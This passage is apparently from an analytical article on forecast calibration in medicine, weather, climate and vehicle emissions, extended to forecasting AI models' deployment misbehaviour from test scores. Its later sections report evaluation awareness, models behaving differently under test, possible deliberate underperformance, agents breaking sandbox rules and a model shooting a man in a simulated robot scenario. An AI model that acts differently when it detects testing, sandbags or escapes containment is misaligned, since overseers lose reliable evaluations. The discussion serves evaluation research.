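2. **Intercept and slope:** $\text{LP}_{\text{new}} = a + b\,\text{LP}$. A value of $b$ below 1 pulls extreme forecasts toward the middle.
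3. **Coefficients:** the statisticians estimate some or all of the $\beta$ values again from the new patients.

*A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk* tested an existing model of hospital-acquired pneumonia on Dutch trauma patients from 2017. The average predicted risk was 6.4%, but 10.6% of the patients developed pneumonia. The calibration slope was about 0.61, and it didn't change when the researchers updated the intercept, because that adds the same constant to every linear predictor.

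The table uses three invented groups with the same average forecast to show what the two updates do, because the study doesn't list individual patients' risks. The last column gives the true risks, assuming a slope of 0.61 describes the error exactly.

| Group | Share of patients | Original forecast | Intercept updated | Intercept and slope updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 70% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
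| Medium risk | 22% | 10.0% | 17.6% | 16.0% |
| High risk | 8% | 35.0% | 50.9% | 33.2% |
| Average | | 6.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The original forecast for the high-risk group was nearly right. Updating only the intercept corrects the average but raises this group's forecast to 50.9%, making it much worse for the patients doctors worry about most. The forecast for the low-risk group is still 2.5 percentage points too low.

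In this example, the second update uses $a = -0.32$ and $b = 0.61$. The intercept $a$ is negative even though the model underestimates risk on average. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* describes a negative intercept as a sign that a model overestimates risk, but that interpretation is reliable only when $b$ is fixed at 1.

Neither update changes the order of the patients, just as an offset or a positive slope left OpenAI's models in the same order. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), also called the C-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed pneumonia had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. The AUC for the Dutch patients was 0.83, and neither update would change it.

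To improve the ranking, the hospital has to change the coefficients, which takes more data. When the researchers re-estimated them from the Dutch patients, the intervals for five of the seven reported odds ratios included 1, the value that indicates no effect. The interval for emergency abdominal surgery ran from 0.09 to 1.58, so the data were compatible with anything from a 91% reduction in the odds of pneumonia to a 58% increase.

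*Effect of model updating strategies*, a South African study of diabetes models, had similar difficulties. For one model, developed in Rotterdam, it reports a C-statistic of 0.58 after updating the intercept, alone or with the slope, and 0.62 after revising coefficients. The 95% intervals, 0.49 to 0.67 and 0.53 to 0.72, overlap heavily. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* revises at most one coefficient, and only if there is clear evidence that its effect differs in the new patients. Even then, the revised model needs another test on patients whose data nobody has used yet.

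The right update can also differ between hospitals. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* tested one model for sick children at two hospitals:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.826 | 0.784 |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Original intercept | −32.888 | −32.888 |
| Updated intercept | −34.393 | −34.201 |
| Test of agreement after the update | p < 0.01 | p = 0.31 |

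The updates divide the predicted odds by 4.5 at the first hospital and by 3.7 at the second. After the update, forecasts and outcomes still clearly disagreed at the first hospital, although the model ranked the children slightly better there. They no longer disagreed significantly at the second, where the slope was already 1. Someone who had tested the model only at the second hospital would have concluded that an offset was enough.

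### Surrogate endpoints in drug trials

A clinical risk model forecasts what will happen to patients under existing care, while a drug trial tests what a new treatment changes. A measurement that forecasts outcomes well can be useless for estimating a treatment's effect.

The true endpoint of a trial is often survival, which takes years and many patients to measure. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumor growth or blood pressure, responds sooner and stands in for the true one. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* states that a good surrogate should predict the treatment's effect on the true endpoint.

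In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave drugs against irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. Patients first tried the drugs, and those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

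Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of 755 patients on a drug, 63 (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they had worked on the surrogate in every one of these patients.

A hypothetical group of patients shows how this can happen. Half have badly damaged hearts, 30 extra beats an hour and an 8% risk of death. The other half have mild damage, 10 extra beats an hour and a 2% risk. A line through these two points perfectly predicts the risk for untreated patients, which rises by 0.3 percentage points for each extra beat an hour. A drug then reduces the average from 20 extra beats an hour to 4, and the line predicts that mortality will fall from 5% to 0.2%. But if the damage causes both the extra beats and the deaths, suppressing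 the beats doesn't prevent any deaths, and mortality stays at 5%. If the drug also kills another 4% of all patients, mortality rises to 9%.

*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* calls this kind of reversal the "surrogate paradox". It also discusses how statistical tests of surrogates can mislead when something, like the heart damage in the example, causes both the surrogate and the outcome.

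Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test in 1989. In the notation of *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods, the main condition is

$$\lambda_T(t \mid S, Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S),$$

where $\lambda_T$ is the rate at which patients reach the true endpoint at time $t$, $S$ is the surrogate and $Z$ is the treatment. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the forecast. The surrogate also has to predict the true endpoint, and a treatment effect on one has to produce an effect on the other. The CAST drugs would fail the main condition, because patients with equally regular heartbeats would face a higher risk if a drug had made them regular.

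Prentice's condition is hard to confirm because it requires showing that the treatment has no remaining effect, and a trial that finds no significant remaining effect may have been too small to detect one. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that the definition may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

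Buyse and colleagues had proposed a different approach in 2000, which uses many trials and separates two kinds of association. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, with $Z_{ij}$ equal to 1 for treatment and 0 for control, they write

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}.$$

Association within patients is the correlation between $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$. It shows whether a patient who does better than others in the same treatment group on the surrogate also does better on the true endpoint. Association across trials concerns $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, the effects of treatment in trial $i$ on the surrogate and on the true endpoint. In its simplest form it is a regression with one point per trial,

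$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + e_i.$$

To forecast a new drug's effect on survival from its effect on tumors, a regulator needs to know how closely the two effects are associated across trials. This association can be weak even when the measure used to forecast survival is strongly associated with it among individual patients, as would be the case for extra heartbeats.

With only a dozen or so trials, the forecast is usually imprecise. Suppose each month of delay in tumor growth goes with half a month of extra survival, and the 95% interval for a new trial extends 1.5 months on each side of the forecast. A drug that delays growth by two months then has a forecast survival gain of one month, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5 months. The interval excludes zero only if the delay is longer than three months. Statisticians call this minimum delay the surrogate threshold effect.

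When trials are scarce, researchers sometimes treat each hospital in a large trial as a separate small trial. This adds points to the regression, but they all come from the same drug, so they can't show whether the relation holds for a drug that works differently. CAST exposed the error of assuming that it does. Only a trial that measures the true endpoint protects against this error.

### Weather forecasts

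Weather services have the best data of the four. They forecast with a numerical model, which calculates how the atmosphere will develop from its current state, and observe the actual temperature and rain a day or two later. The model divides the world into grid cells many kilometers wide, so it makes systematic errors in particular places. For example, it may treat a town in a cold valley as if it were on the nearby plain.

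Model output statistics, or MOS, corrects these errors by regression. NOAA's *What is MOS?* quotes the definition that Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry gave in 1972, according to which the forecaster determines a statistical relationship between the quantity to forecast and the variables that the model predicts for a given time ahead. In its simplest linear form,

$$\hat y = a_0 + a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + \cdots + a_m h_m,$$

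where $\hat y$ might be tomorrow's maximum temperature in the town and the $h$ values might be the model's temperature, humidity and wind. NOAA, the US agency that runs the weather service, also uses recent observations and geographic and climate data as predictors. According to Dallavalle (2020), the first national MOS product, in January 1972, forecast the probability of rain and replaced a product in which forecasters had used their own judgment. Class notes from the University of Maryland still call MOS the gold standard for correcting model output "under ideal circumstances".

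With a single predictor, the fitted forecast is

$$\hat y = \bar y + r\,\frac{s_y}{s_h}\,(h - \bar h),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes, and the other symbols are their averages and standard deviations. Suppose the town's temperature averages 10°C in a given month, the model's forecasts average 12°C, and both have a standard deviation of 5°C. The model forecasts 20°C. If the forecast is for tomorrow and $r$ is 0.9, the corrected value is 17.2°C. If it is for ten days ahead and $r$ is 0.3, the corrected value is 12.4°C.

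The regression removes the average error of two degrees in both cases. It also shrinks the model's departures from normal, and shrinks them more when the model has less skill, so forecasters fit a separate equation for each lead time. The typical remaining error is $s_y\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or 2.2°C for tomorrow and 4.8°C for ten days ahead. The ten-day forecast is hardly better than always forecasting 10°C. Regression on the model's output can't correct the timing of a cold front that the model puts on the wrong day.

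Model output statistics (MOS) needs a long record of forecasts from an unchanged weather model. A daily forecast gives about 730 pairs of forecasts and observations in two years, but forecasters who treat summer and winter separately have fewer pairs for each season. Thunderstorms may occur on only a few of those days, so forecasters often pool data from nearby stations for rare events. A new version of the model may have different errors, in which case the old equations no longer fit.

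Weather services run the new version of a model on past weather, which gives them decades of forecasts to pair with known outcomes before the model makes its first real forecast. *Reforecasts* (Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen, 2006) describes a project that used one fixed version of the US model to produce a forecast for every day since 1979.

### Climate projections

Climate scientists can't pair forecasts with outcomes in this way. A climate model simulates a plausible sequence of weather, not the actual one, so a rainy July 4 in the simulation doesn't predict rain on the real July 4. But over 30 years, simulated and real weather should have similar distributions.

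Quantile mapping forces the two distributions to match. If $F_{\text{model}}(x)$ is the share of simulated days with no more than $x$ millimeters of rain, and $F_{\text{obs}}$ is the same function for the observed days, the corrected value is

$$x_{\text{corrected}} = F_{\text{obs}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{model}}(x)\bigr).$$

If the model's 95th percentile is 8 millimeters a day and the observed one is 12, the method changes a simulated day of 8 millimeters to 12. It likewise maps each of the model's other percentiles to the observed one. Scientists then apply the mapping to simulations of the future.

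This method matches the average, variance and extremes of the past climate, whereas an offset matches only the average. But it never reverses the ranking of two simulated days, and it uses no information about why it rained. *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations* (Maraun et al., 2017) argues that such methods cannot overcome major errors in a model and can produce implausible projections of climate change.

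For example, in a hypothetical region, most rain comes from winter storms, but the model places those storms too far north and produces too many summer showers instead. For simplicity, the correction only multiplies total rainfall by 1.25. In a warmer climate, winter storms bring 20% less rain and summer showers 20% more, and the model predicts both changes correctly.

| Rain, mm | Real | Model | Model, corrected |
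|---|---|---|---|
| Winter storms, today | 70 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Showers, today | 30 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Total, today | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Total, warmer climate | 92 | 84 | 105 |

The corrected model reproduces today's total exactly and forecasts a 5% increase, but actual rainfall decreases by 8%. A full quantile mapping could also match the distribution of daily rain and still give a wrong forecast, because it would be using showers to represent winter storms. The error is a model discrepancy of the kind Kennedy and O'Hagan describe, and it appears only when the causes of rain change in different proportions.

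Maraun and colleagues also warn that the usual check doesn't detect this. Scientists typically fit the correction to one part of the historical record and test it on another. Neither the real climate nor the simulated one changes much between neighboring decades, so the corrected distribution will fit the second part well even if the model produces rain for the wrong reasons. They recommend checking whether the model represents the relevant processes before correcting its output.

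Calibration is also difficult when forecasts and observations differ in scale. A model gives one rainfall value for a whole grid cell, while rain gauges measure single points. Maraun (2013) showed that stretching the cell's value to match the variability at each gauge puts the downpours at all the gauges on the same days. Each gauge then has a realistic record, but the area as a whole has too many extreme days, so someone planning its flood defenses would overestimate the risk.

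### Fuel consumption in the United States

Car regulators measure fuel consumption in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Cars usually use more fuel once they are on the road, where air conditioning, cold weather and fast driving all add to consumption.

The simplest correction is a multiplier. *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that manufacturers most commonly multiply an electric car's laboratory results by 0.7, so a laboratory range of 200 miles becomes 140 on the label. Until 2008, gasoline cars had fixed factors of 0.90 for city driving and 0.78 for highway driving, according to True Driving Cost, an anonymous website that cites EPA.

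A fixed factor gives the same percentage reduction to every car, but an air conditioner may use about as much fuel in an economical car as in a thirsty one. EPA therefore developed a five-cycle method, which adds tests at high speed, with air conditioning, and in the cold. As the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out, a manufacturer can either use a vehicle's own results from all five tests or convert its basic results with an equation that EPA provides. The city equation for 2008 was

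$$\frac{1}{\text{label mpg}} = 0.003259 + 1.1805 \times \frac{1}{\text{laboratory mpg}}.$$

In gallons per mile, this is an offset plus a slope. Its effect on three invented cars is as follows.

| Laboratory result | Old label (× 0.90) | 2008 equation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mpg | 13.5 | 12.2 | −10% |
| 30 mpg | 27.0 | 23.5 | −13% |
| 60 mpg | 54.0 | 43.6 | −19% |

The changes agree with EPA's original proposal, *Motor vehicles; fuel economy labeling*, in which EPA expected city figures to drop by 10% to 20% for most vehicles. The offset lowers the figures more for economical cars, as it should if some fuel use doesn't depend on engine efficiency. EPA updated the calculations again for the 2017 model year.

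The equation describes a typical car, so a car with an unusually efficient air conditioner gets the same reduction as any other car with the same laboratory result. Testing that car in all five cycles would correct the error, because those tests measure the air conditioner's effect on fuel use directly. No label can account for the differences between drivers. EPA intends the figure for average drivers in average conditions, so someone who drives short distances in Minnesota in January should expect to use more fuel than the label states.

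### The gap in Europe

European Union law requires each manufacturer to meet a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars, as measured in laboratory tests. Since burning a liter of fuel releases a fixed amount of carbon dioxide, emissions also measure fuel consumption.

Under the old test, the average car registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory, and by 2016 the gap had grown to about 37% (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, International Council on Clean Transportation). A regulator who kept multiplying laboratory results by 1.04, the correct factor for 2001, would have underestimated the emissions of cars registered in 2016 by about a quarter. The EU began introducing a more realistic test, the WLTP, in 2017, and since 2021 it has required new cars to carry a device that records their fuel use.

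The first results came from 617,194 cars registered in 2021. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) found that road emissions exceeded test values by 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel cars, or 21.2% for the two together, roughly half the gap under the old test.

These cars were only 7.2% of new registrations, and most came from a few manufacturers whose cars could transmit data wirelessly. They were also heavier than average, and heavier cars have larger gaps. Using data from 41% of the conventional cars registered in 2021, Díaz and colleagues estimated a gap of 18% for that year and 19% for cars registered in 2023. Drivers who reported their own consumption on a German website had gaps of only 11% to 12%, perhaps because few of them drove company cars. The choice of cars therefore shifted the estimate by more than the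 real gap changed in two years. The latest official dataset, from the European Environment Agency, is much larger and covers 9.0 million cars registered between 2021 and 2024.

A single multiplier would be unfair to some manufacturers. In the Commission's data, the average gap for petrol cars ranged from 10% to 32% across manufacturers. Multiplying every test result by 1.237 would overstate emissions by 12% for the manufacturer with the smallest gap and understate them by 6% for the one with the largest.

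Plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery and switch to an engine, are a much harder case. The test multiplies their engine emissions by the regulation's estimate of the share of driving that uses the engine, which assumes that drivers charge often. The next table gives emissions in grams per kilometer. The 2021 figures are the Commission's, and those for later years come from T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, a September 2026 analysis of official data by a group that campaigns against plug-in hybrids.

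| Year of registration | Test | Road | Road ÷ test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 39.5 | 139.5 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

The 2021 multiplier would have given a forecast of 99 grams for 2023, and the 2023 multiplier would have given 118 grams for 2024. Assuming that road emissions would stay the same would have given much more accurate forecasts of 139.5 and 138 grams, even though the test result improved from year to year.

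This happens when the test's assumption about charging depends on the car's design. Suppose a car emits 150 grams when running on its engine, and the test assumes that drivers cover 80% of the distance on electricity, but they really cover 25%. The test value is 30 grams and the road value is 112.5, a ratio of 3.75. The next model has a bigger battery, so the test assumes 90%, but drivers manage 35%. The test value is then 15 and the road value 97.5, a ratio of 6.5. The old multiplier would forecast only 56, because scaling the result can't correct a wrong assumption about how people use the car.

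*Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study of 7.7 million cars by the European Commission's research center, identifies the share of electric driving as the main cause of variation between plug-in hybrids. For conventional cars, weight and engine power matter most. To get a stable correction for plug-in hybrids, a regulator therefore has to measure how people charge and drive them. The EU is lowering its assumed electric share in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. Carmakers are lobbying to cancel the 2027 step, and the European Parliament is due to vote on the car emission rules in November 2026.

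The test has also made emissions appear to fall more than they did. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average emissions from new cars fell by 28% in official figures between 2018 and 2023, but by 15% on the road. Excluding cars with no tailpipe emissions, the average fell by 16% in official figures and by only 1% on the road.

### Three differences that matter for AI

The four fields differ in how many past forecasts they can compare with outcomes, how stable the system being forecast is, and whether anyone gains by doing well on the early measurement. The table lists weather and climate separately because they differ on the first two points.

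| Practice | Past pairs | What changes | Incentive to optimize the early measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical risk models | One per patient | Patients and treatments, usually slowly | Weak |
| Surrogate endpoints | One per trial | The way each new drug works | Strong |
| Weather forecasts | One per day and place | The forecasting model | Weak |
| Climate projections | None for the future climate | The climate itself | Weak |
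| Vehicle tests | One per car, but few model years | Cars and how people use them | Strong |
| AI evaluations | One per release and type of misbehavior | The model and its users | Strong |

In the number of pairs available for calibration, AI evaluation most resembles the study of surrogate endpoints in medicine. A trial with 10,000 patients adds one point to the regression across trials, and a model release with 700,000 graded conversations adds one point to the regression of deployment rates on test scores. OpenAI had three such points when it forecast GPT-5.4's rates. Dividing the traffic by country or week would add points, but they would all describe the same model, just as the hospitals in a drug trial all test the same drug.

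Weather services avoid this limit by running a new model on old weather data and comparing its forecasts with the weather that followed. This works because the rain that fell in 1985 doesn't depend on which model forecasts it. A developer can similarly run a new AI model on old conversations, but the deployment outcome is the new model's own behavior, which nobody can observe until after release.

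**Stability.** Under Europe's old test, the ratio of road to test emissions rose by a factor of 1.3 in 15 years. For plug-in hybrids, it rose by a factor of 1.7 between 2021 and 2024. The ratio of the harassment rate in deployment to the score on hard prompts was 1.8 times as high for GPT-5.1 as for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. This is one category in one release and may be unusual, but it suggests that a relation fitted to AI evaluations goes out of date much sooner than one fitted to vehicle tests.

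Outside conditions can change too. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organization, estimates that lowering the daytime motorway speed limit from 130 to 100 kilometers per hour reduced emissions from petrol and diesel cars by about 3%, with no change to the cars. Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If a hospital gives extra care to patients forecast to be at high risk of pneumonia and fewer of them develop it, the model will appear to have overestimated their risk. Similarly, if an AI developer fixes problems just before release, its earlier evaluations will appear to have overestimated the AI model's risk.

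**Incentives.** Carmakers can design cars to do well on the test, whereas a weather service can't change the weather to match its forecast. A CO2 reduction measured in the laboratory counts toward the EU target whether or not it also occurs on the road. In the United States, EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates* lists Hyundai, Kia, Ford, BMW, Mercedes and several Volkswagen brands among the manufacturers with updated labels, and requires a correction whenever new information shows that a figure is too high. AI developers also choose and run their own tests and use the results to improve their models, so selecting for high test scores can make those scores less predictive of deployment outcomes.

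Europe responded by measuring the outcome in every new car and no longer relying only on manufacturers to report it. Since May 2023, national authorities have had to collect the readings during roadworthiness inspections. The European Environment Agency publishes the data, so Díaz and colleagues could calculate the gap themselves. By contrast, OpenAI is the only source for ChatGPT's misbehavior rates.

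## When the fitted relation fails for the next model

A developer learns a correction from models already in use and applies it to a new one. This works only if the new model's test score relates to its behavior in use in the same way as earlier models' scores did. That relation can change if the model responds differently to tests than to real work, if the developer chooses the candidate with the best score or trains on material that resembles the test, or if users bring different tasks.

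### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A detector, which was a fresh copy of GPT-5.2, read whole transcripts and classified each as a test or real use. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Another monitor searched for "metagaming", which is reasoning about graders and oversight.

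| Measure | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The tests ranged from a high-school mathematics competition and coding benchmarks to scenarios that tempt a model to scheme or cheat. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In real traffic, its false alarms came mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. When GPT-5.2 continued real conversations in a replay instead of taking these tests, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic.

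The detector's near-perfect record shows that GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real work when asked, but not that it considers the question during a test or acts differently when it does. If every model recognized every test and reacted the same way, recognition would not harm calibration, because the fitted relation would already include the effect.

But rates of evaluation awareness differ between models. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organization Apollo Research, gives rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures for newer Claude models from Anthropic's examination of their internal activity during tests. Awareness appeared to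 shape a substantive choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema complains that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior. A developer would need both to correct a score.

Making tests more realistic helps only for a while. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, which is better at spotting invented data and inconsistent tool responses. Replays of real coding tasks have the same weakness whenever another model simulates the tool responses. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists further remedies, such as keeping information about evaluations out of the training data and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. Each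 remedy changes how the test works, so scores from before and after the change don't belong in the same fit.

### Six models that did worse when tested

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluation than in similar decisions in real use. The usual fear is the opposite, that models behave well when they know they are being watched.

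Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) compares a test of whether agents respect warnings with real cases from anonymized Codex records. Success rates were between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in the real cases. The models stated that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

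A model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more than whether it noticed the test. The success rate was 46.1% across all attempts, 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A model that suspects an attack presumably treats the warning as part of the attack and continues.

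These success rates alone don't prove that the guess caused the behavior, since confusing cases could lead to both wrong guesses and failures. To test for causation, Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

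A test score can therefore change while behavior in use stays the same. If the success rates stay fixed at 61.3% and 22.8%, and we ignore attempts with no guess or some other guess, a model that guesses correctly 60% of the time will score 45.9%, and one that guesses correctly 80% of the time will score 53.6%. The second model scores nearly eight points higher even if both treat warnings identically in real work.

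Awareness may not explain the whole gap. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases with real ones only approximately, so the test cases may have been harder. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this kind of problem evaluation-deployment mismatch and notes that it can remain even when a model mistakes the test for deployment. For example, a model might design a company's security well in a convincing test but behave differently when it is deployed as one part of a larger security system.

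### Why a constant correction can point the wrong way

In the research that Hobbhahn describes, the gap had the opposite sign. Models behaved in covertly harmful ways more often when researchers removed their awareness of the test and less often when researchers added it, so a test would make those models look safer than they are.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can also understate what a model can do if the model deliberately underperforms. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's concern that a model could do this either to avoid behaving dishonestly or to be deployed with less monitoring.

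Even announcing a test doesn't always have the same effect. A Romanian news report, *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet*, describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 controlled an armed delivery robot in a virtual world. In a scenario where a man was beating a warehouse worker, the model shot him in 7 of 10 runs, but in only 1 of 10 when the researchers told it that the events were simulated. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten runs per condition and the researchers tried several models and scenarios. Telling a model that events are simulated also differs from telling it that it is being evaluated. A model told only that it is being evaluated may still treat its actions as having real consequences, whereas one told that the victim is simulated has less reason to shoot as an emergency measure.

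A developer can't tell from what models generally do whether the next model will behave better or worse in testing than in use. If its gap has the opposite sign from that of past models, an offset learned from them increases the forecast error. Suppose past models respected warnings 20 percentage points less often in the test than in use, so the developer adds 20 points to each new score. The next model respects warnings 80% of the time in the test but 70% of the time in use. The uncorrected score would have been off by 10 points, while the corrected forecast of 100% is off by 30.

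Adding a constant also fails when the gap between test and deployment keeps the same sign but varies in size. The gaps that Infobae reports range from 10.2 to 37.4 points. If two models both scored 50% in the test and had the smallest and largest of these gaps, they would succeed 60.2% and 87.4% of the time in use, and the first would fail about three times as often as the second. Adding 23.8 points, halfway between the two gaps, gives a forecast of 73.8% for both, which is 13.6 points too high for the first model and 13.6 points too low for the second.

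OpenAI says models with better scores in this test still tended to do better in real use, so the test helped to compare models even though it misjudged their level. Hsu and Arnesen also found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated the wrong objective. A developer could measure how often a model does this before release and add it to the fit as a second predictor. But six models are very few for fitting two predictors, and the second one counts only what models write down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring outputs will miss any model that acts on awareness without stating it.

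### Choosing the best score

Before a release, a developer usually has several candidate versions of a model. If it picks the version with the best test score, that score will tend to overstate the version's performance, because it was probably due in part to luck. On a second test, the version's score will tend to move toward the average of the candidates, an effect called regression to the mean.

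Let the candidates' true failure rates on the test average 10%, with a standard deviation of $s_t = 1$ percentage point. A test of 900 prompts adds chance error with a standard deviation of $s_e = 1$ point. If both are normally distributed, the expected true rate of a candidate with score $x$ is

$$\text{average} + \frac{s_t^2}{s_t^2 + s_e^2}\,(x - \text{average}).$$

With five candidates, the lowest score averages about 8.4%. The fraction in the formula is one half, so half of the apparent advantage of the candidate with that score is luck, and its true rate is about 9.2%. With 20 candidates, the lowest score averages about 7.4%, and the true rate of the candidate with that score is about 8.7%.

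How much this distorts the forecast depends on how the developer chose earlier models. If it always picked the best of five, the earlier scores were too low by about the same degree, and the fitted relation already accounts for that. The forecast goes wrong when the number of candidates or the size of the test changes. Suppose the earlier models had only one candidate each, and a score of 10% went with 50 misbehaviors per 100,000 turns in use. A proportional forecast for the best of five would be 42, when its true test rate implies 46. Retesting the chosen model on fresh prompts would remove this error.

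A second test can't remove all of it if some real differences between candidates affect results only in the test, such as how they respond to its format. If these differences account for half of the variance in true rates, the expected rate in use is 48, and the winner will keep its test-only advantage no matter how many prompts the developer adds.

### Training on the score

Training can improve a score far more than selection can, and the improvement need not come from luck. In the same example, the developer trains a model on prompts that resemble the test until it fails on only 2%. Fresh prompts of the same kind confirm the 2%, so the score needs no correction for regression to the mean. The old relation gives a forecast of 10 per 100,000. But if most misbehavior comes from conversations unlike the test, the rate in use might fall only to 45 per 100,000, 4.5 times the forecast. Detecting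 this error would require a different kind of test or data from real use. Regulators face the same problem when carmakers improve their laboratory results without lowering emissions on the road.

Training of this kind is legitimate and may well make the model safer in use, but nobody knows by how much. Anthropic's Siren test puts an agent in a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it) with something useful just outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 broke the rules 25.8% of the time and Mythos 5.1 12.7%, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models. Anthropic had given the newer models extra training against breaking rules in autonomous work, and one of the test's developers said this could be a main reason for the improvement. A multiplier fitted to Mythos 5 would imply that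 sandbox violations in real use had fallen by a factor of 16 to 43, but the article gives no rates from real use to check this against.

The relation between test and deployment results broke down for OpenAI's hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 no longer failed on any of them, but its failure rate in deployment was only slightly below GPT-5.2's. Training on similar prompts could explain this, and so could a test that had become too easy in other ways. Williams and colleagues don't give a cause. Replays of ordinary conversations are harder to train for by accident because they cover whatever users asked, but training on those same conversations would also make the replays unreliable as a test.

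### Changes in use

A model's misbehavior rate can change even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the product may have caused some of this variation.

Chance probably contributes too. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven and a half weeks. If the weekly rates come from this sample and the conversations were spread evenly, each week has about 27,000 conversations and only 15 cases of harassment. Two weeks with the same true rate would then typically differ by a factor of about 1.3. The comparison is still a reason not to fit a relation to whichever week is available, because a low rate in one week can be mistaken for a safer model.

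Seasons, world events, new applications and new connections to other companies' software can all change what users ask. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 of every 100,000 ordinary turns and 400 of every 100,000 turns with tools. If 10% of turns use tools, the overall rate is 76 per 100,000. If that share rises to 30%, the rate rises to 148, although the model and its test score haven't changed. A developer who has only fitted the overall rate to the test score cannot predict this increase. Measuring the two rates separately lets the developer reweight them as the traffic changes.

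Reweighting doesn't work for a tool that nobody has used yet. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Chat results may be a poor substitute for tests of a model using tools. Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* (2025) describes a study in which researchers at the software company Intuit tested 13 open models in ten scenarios with tools. The models' scores for following rules in chat correlated only moderately with their scores for following rules as agents. Resistance to general jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules, had a weak negative correlation with resistance in the agent scenarios.

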